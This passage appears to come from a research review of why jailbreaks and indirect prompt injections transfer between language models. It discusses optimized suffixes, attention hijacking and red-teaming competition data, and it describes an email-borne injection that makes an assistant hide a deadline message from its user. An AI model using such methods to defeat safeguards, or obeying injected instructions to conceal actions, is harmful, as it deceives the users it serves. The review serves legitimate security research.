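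Their main analysis concerns success on new requests to the same model, which is universality rather than transfer. They paired every suffix with the 99 requests other than its own, which gave 990,000 pairs per model, and used logistic regression to predict which pairs produced a jailbreak. The regression gives each request and each suffix its own baseline, because some requests are easy to jailbreak with almost any suffix and some suffixes work on many requests.

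The table shows the coefficients from a regression that includes all three quantities. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation. The last column shows a test across models, discussed below.

| Predictor | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes tried on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
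| Refusal alignment | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal alignment mattered more. On Qwen, the regression predicts a 2.9% chance of success for a pair with average values. Increasing push by one standard deviation raises that to 39%, while the same increase in sideways shift raises it only to 3.8%.

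Sideways shift looked more important when it was the only predictor, with a positive effect on all four models. When push was added to the regression, the effect turned negative on two of them. This is probably because suffixes that change the activation a lot tend to change it in both directions, so sideways shift alone is partly a proxy for push.

In a separate regression, the researchers found that a suffix was more likely to work on requests that resembled its original one, but this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation on any model and almost none on Vicuna.

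The result for push is less surprising than its size suggests, because Ball and colleagues measured the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. By then, a large push may mostly show that the suffix has already worked. The result helps explain how successful suffixes work, but it doesn't show which properties of a suffix produce the push.

### Tests across models

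The tests across models were much smaller. Ball and colleagues moved suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, testing 9,900 pairs in each direction. That number matches 100 suffixes tried on 99 requests each, which implies that a suffix had to work on both a new model and a new request. A low success rate could therefore reflect poor universality as well as poor transfer.

When suffixes from Llama 3.2 were tried on Qwen, push was again the strongest predictor, slightly ahead of refusal alignment. When suffixes from Qwen were tried on Llama 3.2, none of the three quantities had a significant effect, probably because so few attacks succeeded.

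Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. It could mean that a model that is harder to jailbreak yields better suffixes, but Qwen was also the easier target. Suffixes made on Qwen worked on other Qwen requests more often than suffixes did within any of the other three models. Trying both sets of suffixes on a third model would separate the two explanations. (Deployed models show a similar asymmetry, which the next section covers.)

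The coefficients for Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen resemble those for Qwen's own suffixes, which suggests that this regression measures push on the target model, Qwen. If so, push explains a transfer but can't predict one from the source model alone. Prediction would require that suffixes with a large push on the source also have a large push on the target. The internal vectors in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* rarely worked beyond their source model and its close relatives, which is a reason not to assume this.

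### Jailbreak strength and similar representations

In a study later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues compared 33 types of jailbreak across 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They found two predictors of transfer: how strong the jailbreak is on the source model and how similar the source and target models' representations are.

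A jailbreak's strength is its average score over ten answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfilled the harmful request. A single answer would have been a poor measure of strength because, for nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included both a 0 and a 1.

To compute the similarity score, the researchers run the same set of harmless prompts through both models. For each prompt, they list the prompts with the nearest representations in each model and calculate the share that appears in both lists. If each list has ten entries and four match, the score for that prompt is 0.4. The similarity of the two models is the average score over all prompts.

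This score can compare models whose representations have different lengths. It also ignores rotation, so two models whose representations differ only by a rotation would score 1. Ignoring rotation makes sense for text jailbreaks because they attack the input. In the pair of simple networks described in the section on image jailbreaks, input attacks transferred perfectly even though the internal numbers differed.

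Jailbreaks transferred more often when they were stronger and when the models were more similar. Prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in cipher. Angell and colleagues think that prompts in natural language use representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

### What the distillation experiment changed

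To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues trained source models to imitate target models' answers to harmless requests, as mentioned in the first section. They used three pairs of models from different families. The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other two. These increases are large, given that scores between separately developed models rarely exceeded 0.5.

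They then selected the jailbreaks whose strength on the source model exceeded a threshold and measured how well those worked on the target model. Transfer improved in all three pairs at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. New suffixes optimized on the retrained source models also transferred better than suffixes optimized on the original models.

The result for existing jailbreaks shows that the transfer rate can rise considerably without any change in the attacks. The prompts and the target model were the same before and after the training, so no jailbreak became more effective against the target. The training changed which prompts passed the strength threshold on the source model, and the prompts that passed afterward were more likely to work on the target too.

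The experiment is weaker evidence that similarity itself was the cause. Imitating another model's answers can change a model's style and its tendency to refuse as well as its representations. Similarity also leveled off early in training, while transfer followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. Imitation between models of the same family barely changed their similarity, so it could serve as a control. If transfer improved there too, something other than similarity would have to explain it.

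Other evidence connects similar models with similar weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) used a simple classifier on a pretrained model's representations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version that the classifier had not seen. The classifier was right about 75% of the time for versions of Llama 2, although how impressive that is depends on how many of the jailbreaks worked. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, found that models with similar responses tend to have similar overall jailbreak rates, but models with similar rates may fail on different prompts.

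### Which part of a jailbreak's strength is shared

Chang and colleagues compared strength across models in more detail. For each of their 150 small models, they recorded how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts got an answer instead of a refusal in 20 tries, then compared the results between pairs of models. Their measure is close to Angell and colleagues' measure of strength, except that it ignores how useful the answer is.

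| What the two models share | Correlation between their per-prompt rates | Success of one model's strongest tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | Same template works best on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 67% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% | 27% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 91.9% | – |

The researchers adjusted the correlations for the randomness of 20 samples. To avoid choosing prompts that had done well by chance, they used half of the first model's samples to pick the strongest tenth and scored that model on the other half.

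By this measure, strength predicts success on other models very well. A model's strongest prompts worked nearly as often on a model with different pretraining data. The 58.7% carry-over rate from the first section looks much worse because a prompt counts only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time on both models. A prompt that works 95% of the time on one model and 85% on the other fails that test but hardly lowers the average.

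Part of the agreement between models comes from prompts that are strong or weak on almost any model. Of the prompts, 1,212 place one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 jailbreak templates. Chang and colleagues used these prompts to estimate how effective each template was and how readily each model answered each request, then subtracted both effects, leaving the success that depends on the particular combination of template and request. Models from the same pretraining run correlated more strongly than models from separate runs on the same data, by 0.21 before the subtraction and 0.53 after it.

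A jailbreak's strength on one model therefore seems to have a general part, which other models share, and a part mostly specific to that pretraining run. GCG, an optimized attack, searches for whatever works on its source model, so its jailbreaks probably rely more on the specific part than ready-made templates do. Two jailbreaks that are equally strong on the source model could then have very different chances of transferring.

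Commercial models may agree less than these 150 models, almost all of which share an architecture, a size and a safety-training method. The judge was also lenient, putting the average success rate at 52.8%, while an audit of its labels implied 27.8%. If it often wrongly labeled the same vague answers as compliance, the models would appear more alike than they are. When two of the researchers labeled a sample of answers, the gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs remained but was somewhat smaller.

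### Suffixes that dominate attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, looked for a property that distinguishes the suffixes that work on many requests. Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. Between the user's text and the model's answer, a chat system inserts a few fixed tokens, and the researchers measured how much the suffix contributes to attention at the last of these. If Y is the total attention output there and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

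(Yₛ · Y) / |Y|²

The shares of all tokens add up to 1, so when the suffix's share is large, the harmful request contributes little.

The team made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. In a sample of 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests jailbroken was 0.55 at layer 20, but weak or absent in the first and last layers. The pattern persisted among only the attempts that the model refused, so dominance isn't just a consequence of success.

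This mechanism also appears to be necessary, since blocking the flow of information from the suffix to the fixed tokens made nearly every successful jailbreak fail. A milder intervention, which weakened the largest 1% of contributions from the user's text, reduced the success rate of a difficult set of GCG attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. It lowered scores on two tests of ordinary ability by at most about two points.

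Ben-Tov and colleagues tested new requests on the same model but did not test other models. Dominating attention might still help a suffix transfer, since other chat models also insert fixed tokens before the answer. But a suffix could dominate attention by exploiting one model's learned parameters, in which case its dominance would do little to predict whether it works on other models.

### Whether these predictors could explain attack robustness

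Strength is the most plausible common cause of robustness and transfer, since a wide margin helps an attack survive both a perturbation and a change of model, as in the toy case in the section on theory. It is a more convincing explanation within one kind of jailbreak than between kinds. In *JailbreakBench*, for example, GCG was stronger than PAIR on undefended Vicuna but far more fragile.

Angell and colleagues' measure of strength also has a ceiling. Suppose two prompts both score 1.0 on all ten unaltered tries, but one survives 90% of small alterations and the other 20%. Their measured strength is identical, even though one may have a much larger margin. A perturbation test could reveal that difference. If robustness still predicted transfer among jailbreaks of equal measured strength, this might be because robustness is a finer measure of strength.

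Suffix push has no such ceiling, which makes it a better candidate for the margin. A suffix with more push than it needs could lose some and still prevent a refusal. But a changed character that alters the suffix's tokens might remove nearly all of the push, however large it was. Researchers could test this by measuring the push of altered copies, which doesn't require generating any answers.

Refusal alignment could create a misleading link between robustness and transfer because it depends on the request rather than the attack. If several models have only a weak tendency to refuse a request, even a mediocre jailbreak for it may survive perturbation and transfer to all of them. Comparing robust and fragile jailbreaks for the same request avoids this problem.

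The similarity between a source model and a target model is the same for every attack, so it can't explain why one jailbreak transfers between them and another doesn't. The exception is if similarity matters more for some types of jailbreak, as the contrast between personas and ciphers suggests. Similarity can also make transfer rates vary so much between pairs of models that a real effect of robustness is hard to see in pooled data.

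None of the studies reported here included survival under perturbation as a predictor of transfer alongside these other properties. They therefore can't show whether robustness adds any information about transfer beyond strength and push, or whether its effect is even positive. A regression that could show this would use only successful jailbreaks of one kind, with push measured on the source model:

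log-odds of transfer = b₁ × strength + b₂ × push + b₃ × survival + baselines for each request and target model

If b₃ were close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, robustness would look like a by-product of strength and push. A negative b₃ would mean that, among equally strong attacks, the more robust ones transfer less, perhaps because they rely on features specific to the source model. A positive b₃ could mean that robustness helps transfer, or that strength and push measure the margin imperfectly. Only an experiment that makes the same attacks more robust without making them stronger could distinguish between those two explanations.

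Transfer could have an additional predictor beyond those Ball and colleagues studied. When they moved suffixes from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the quantities they measured and the interactions between them accounted for 35% of the variation in success. Unexplained differences between individual suffixes and requests accounted for another 31%. Some suffixes may have done better because they were more robust, but the regression would look the same if the reason were something else. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 would be poorly suited to testing this, because even 9,900 attempts produced too few successes to reveal an effect of push.

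## Red-teaming competitions and human testing

The statistical studies mostly used automated attacks or ready-made prompts on open models. Red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it, provides attacks that people wrote against commercial models. After two large public competitions, the organizers tested attacks that had succeeded on one model against the others. Both times, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models transferred best. This finding concerns model robustness, because neither competition tested whether an attack still works after small changes to its text.

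### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, an indirect prompt injection is an attack on the user, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also calls this "agent hijacking".

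In one competition scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of one email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To detect the attack, the model has to distinguish instructions in an email from instructions given by the user. It can't rely on the content of the request, as it often can with a jailbreak, because marking an email as read is harmless in itself.

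Injections and jailbreaks may exploit different weaknesses, so results for one may not hold for the other. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which participants succeeded 27.1% of the time with indirect injections and 5.7% of the time when they addressed the agent directly.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, which made the task easier than most real attacks. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the action from the user for the attempt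 to succeed.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues then selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models and two others, but left out attacks that needed images when testing models that couldn't process them.

| Source model | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
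|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (its own attacks) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Transfer between models was very uneven. Attacks from Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus (or at most one, if the paper rounded 0.4% down to 0%). Opus was also the hardest target across all sources. Of the 2,679 attacks, 2.5% worked on it, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL.

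The 2025 competition was larger, with about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants on 22 models. The organizers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tested them on 19 models. Attacks that had worked on more robust models again generalized better, and models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, Zou put the share of attacks that transfer at 15% to 50%.

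### Selection can produce the asymmetry

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies. That may be true, but the same pattern can arise even if the two groups of attacks don't differ in kind.

Suppose attack strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Model A fails against any attack stronger than 9, and model B against any attack stronger than 5. Every attack that beats A also beats B, so transfer from A to B is 100%. Only a fifth of the attacks that beat B also beat A, so transfer from B to A is 20%. This difference arises because A withstands weaker attacks that beat B, even though the attacks that beat A weren't made in a special way.

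This explanation applies less well when the source model is an adversarially trained image classifier, because experiments with these classifiers usually count every attack image, not just the ones that worked on the source model.

We can also use the example to predict roughly how often attacks transfer to a more robust model. If all models faced the same attacks, the share of one model's successful attacks that also beat a more robust model would equal the ratio of their attack success rates. Participants succeeded 1.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, so half of the attacks that beat Sonnet should also beat Opus. An attack doesn't always work twice, so a transfer rate from 25% to 50% would be reasonable.

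Between 12% and about 30% of the 150 attacks from Sonnet worked on Opus. Only about 67 of all 2,679 attacks worked on Opus, and at least 22 of those came from Opus itself, which leaves at most about 45 from Sonnet. Selection and chance could explain a rate near 30%, but a rate near 12% would suggest that some attacks depended on weaknesses particular to Sonnet.

Other evidence shows that a single scale of strength is too simple. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, tested 13 attack methods on ten models. ReNeLLM succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on Qwen2.5-Max, while PAIR succeeded 14.0% of the time on Claude and 47.5% on Qwen2.5-Max. If a single scale were enough, the same model would be harder to attack with both methods.

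The scenarios could also explain part of the asymmetry. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 were the easiest to attack on every model, attacks that worked on Opus would transfer well partly because of the scenarios. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would remove this effect.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives another sign that Opus 4.5's weaknesses are concentrated. On a different Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt independently had the same 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some tasks evidently resisted all 100 attempts.

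### Attacks that transfer well can be fragile on their source

The example with models A and B has a further consequence. Suppose that changing a few words lowers an attack's strength by 0.5.

| Attacks that beat | Still work on that model after the change | Unchanged attacks that work on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (strength above 9) | 50% | 100% |
| Model B (strength above 5) | 90% | 20% |

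The attacks on model A transfer far better but are more fragile on A itself, because attacks that succeed against a very robust model usually succeed by a small margin. The same attacks would be very robust on model B, where they all succeed by a margin of at least 4.

An attack's robustness therefore depends on the model as well as the attack, and pooling attacks from different source models could make robust attacks appear to transfer worse. Among the attacks on B alone, the robust ones transfer better. All of the attacks that transfer to A survive the change on B, while an eighth of those that don't transfer fail. A fair test has to compare attacks made on the same source model.

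The competition data can't show whether real attacks behave like this, because every rerun used the original text. The competition selected attacks only for working on a particular model, whereas the ArrAttack study selected prompts that still worked with altered characters. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off filters and similar safeguards, so participants mainly faced the models' own resistance. The results are indirect evidence about what happens when a perturbation defense makes attacks harder.

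### Danger per success and yield

An attack that beats Opus 4.5 is much more dangerous to other models than an average attack on Qwen3 VL. But participants found very few of them. To know whether attacking a robust model produces more danger overall, we need the yield, which is the number of transferable attacks per 1,000 attempts:

yield = successes per 1,000 attempts × transfer rate

About 5 in 1,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. At transfer rates of 44% to 81%, 2 to 4 of those 5 successful attacks would also work on a given other model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 85 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, so only 3% to 5% of those attacks would need to transfer to produce the same number.

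If Gemini's attacks transferred as well as those from Qwen3 VL, another vulnerable model, the yield from Gemini would be much higher. At Qwen's transfer rates of 25% to 64%, 1,000 attempts on Gemini would produce 21 to 54 attacks that work on a given vulnerable target. Qwen's attacks transferred to Sonnet 4.5 at a rate of 1%, and at that rate the same 1,000 attempts would produce about one attack that works on Sonnet, fewer than the 2 to 4 from Opus. By this estimate, a vulnerable source model produces more attacks that work on vulnerable targets, but a robust one may produce more that work on robust targets.

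An attacker who can try the target directly has less reason to use another model. A thousand attempts on Sonnet gave about 10 successes, and at least half of Sonnet's attacks worked again when rerun. That leaves at least 5 repeatable attacks, more than the attacker would get by transferring attacks from Opus. Transfer is most useful when attempts on the target are expensive or likely to attract attention.

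These estimates assume that every attempt took the same effort, but effort varied. Participants chose how long to spend on each model and scenario, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. A skilled person may have put more thought into each attempt on a hard model. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates, so large differences in the number of attackers are unlikely to explain the results. Time spent per successful attack would be a better basis for comparing yields than the number of attempts.

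### Reruns, copying and repeated templates

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. Some of the original successes were luck, since the researchers had selected attacks that worked at least once, but luck can't explain most of them. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance of working, only about one rerun in 200 would have succeeded, but at least half did.

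These failures suggest judging transfer against an attack's success rate on its source model. An attack that works half the time there can't be expected to work every time elsewhere. By that standard, a 44% transfer rate from Opus is close to what a model with the same weakness might show. Running each attack 20 times on every model, including its source, would distinguish poor transfer from randomness.

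The published transfer rates may also understate how often the harmful action itself transferred. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a failure if the second model carried out the action but mentioned it to the user.

Reusing attacks across models has the opposite effect. A participant could find an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and then try it on Opus 4.5. If it worked on both, the dataset would include an Opus attack that had already worked on Gemini, and the rerun would count this as transfer. Gray Swan gave each participant different false names for the models, but this didn't prevent anyone from reusing an attack.

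This problem may be especially large for OpenAI's o3 in the 2025 competition. Attacks from o3 were among the most transferable, but the organizers added the model late, after participants had had time to find attacks that worked on other models. The order of each participant's attempts would show which attacks were first tried on the model they are credited to.

Many attacks also share nearly the same wording. In the 2026 competition, one participant contributed a group of 63 near-identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Near-copies are not independent evidence. Even if all 44 attacks from Opus were independent, a transfer rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and repeated wording would widen it.

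### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has continued to run competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on 1,804 attacks from the first half of the year, across 37 scenarios. The table shows the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
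| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other non-Claude models | – | – | 24–53% |

These rates measure transfer because Anthropic leaves out the models that participants attacked in the competitions. Attacks are often tailored to those models, which makes the models look worse. The attacks' greater success on the models they were developed against is another reason to doubt that attacks differ only in general strength.

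Attacks found earlier in 2026 could still work against many newer models, but rarely against the latest Claude models. The results don't show whether attacks from robust models still transfer best, because Gray Swan selected attacks that transferred well and the system card doesn't break down the results by source model. Testing conditions also differed. Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, which sent some requests to an older model, while other developers' models ran through their public services, with whatever safeguards those include.

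For a separate test, the system card does name the source model. Anthropic collected attacks on browser agents by testing the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, then tried them on newer models in 110 environments, ten times each. Without Anthropic's usual safeguards against prompt injection, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts.

In about 11% of attempts, a classifier passed the session from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, and 20 of the 29 successes occurred in those sessions, a success rate of about 17%. When Fable 5.1 handled the whole session, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. This fits the earlier finding that related models share weaknesses, if Opus 4.8 is more similar to Opus 4.7 than Fable 5.1 is. But the classifiers react to cybersecurity content, so the two groups of sessions probably involved different tasks.

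### Human attacks on one model at five levels of reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested human-written jailbreaks on a single model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which can spend more or less computation reasoning before it answers. Forty red-teamers attacked it at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels, so every level received 80 prompts that had succeeded at other levels.

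| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

More reasoning made the model harder to attack directly and, up to level 3, more resistant to prompts from other levels. This doesn't show that prompts from higher levels transfer better, because Zaremba and colleagues group the results by the level on which they tested the prompts. They tested level 1 only with prompts that had succeeded against higher levels, and level 5 only with prompts from lower ones. The gap between 36% and 19% could reflect the strength of the prompts as well as the resistance of the model. Regrouping the same 400 results by source level would show whether prompts from higher levels transfer better.

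At the reported averages, 1,000 attempts would produce about 91 successful prompts at level 1 and 44 at level 5. Level 5 prompts would have to transfer about twice as often as level 1 prompts for the same number to transfer.

Transfer rates between different settings of the same model are surprisingly low, perhaps partly because some prompts worked by chance the first time. The researchers report no reruns at the original setting, so we can't tell how often a prompt would have worked again with nothing changed.

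### Stability and transfer across 13 jailbreak methods

In their survey, Xu and colleagues measured transfer and a property they call stability. They made jailbreaks on four source models and tried them on three others. They found no method that was highly effective, transferred well, used few resources and was highly stable.

| Method | Average success on ten models | Transfer success | Transfer ratio | Stability score (lower is more stable) |
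|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 43.4% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| PAP | 48.6% | 35.8% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 32.3% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 18.0% | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| DrAttack | 25.6% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.12 |

Across all 13 methods, the rank correlation with transfer success, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.65 for average success but only 0.14 for stability. Methods that work well in general also tend to transfer, but being stable makes a method hardly more likely to transfer.

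This is not evidence against a link between attack robustness and transfer, because stability here doesn't measure whether a jailbreak survives changes to its text. The researchers generated ten jailbreaks with the same method for each of 12 harmful questions. The published scores match the standard deviation of the ten yes-or-no results, averaged over the questions. The standard deviation is zero whether all ten jailbreaks work or all ten fail, so a method that consistently fails can look very stable.

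The transfer ratio can also mislead. It divides the success rate on the target model by the rate on the source model, and the target rate includes prompts that failed on the source. If a method works on 2% of requests on the source and 8% on the target, its ratio is 4, even if no prompt worked on both. A high ratio can also go with a low success rate. DrAttack has the highest ratio of the 13 methods, 2.62, but its prompts worked on the target models only 11.4% of the time.

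Xu and colleagues suggest that ratios above 1 arise when the source model is safer than the target. A prompt can fail on the safer model and still work on the target. The competitions show a similar asymmetry, but their reruns used only attacks that had succeeded at least once on their source model.

### Publishing attacks that transfer

Publishing the attacks from a competition carries a risk because attacks on open models can also work on commercial ones. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, none of which had worked on any closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received the full dataset.

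In deciding whether to publish attacks, the danger of each successful attack matters more than how often attempts succeed, because anyone can copy a published attack no matter how many attempts it took to find. Publishing the 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 would therefore have been much riskier than publishing 44 typical attacks from Qwen3 VL.

It is sensible to test whether an attack transfers before publishing it, but one run per model can miss many attacks that do. Ten of the 15 models in the reruns were closed. An attack with an independent 10% chance of working on each closed model would fail on all ten about 35% of the time and so pass the test. Published attacks may also work on other open models, on closed models released later, or after someone modifies the attacks.

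Outside researchers also can't use the published set to compare attacks that transfer to closed models with attacks that don't, because the policy excludes every attack that reached a closed model. The two government institutes could make that comparison and check whether the attacks that survive small random changes are the ones that transfer.
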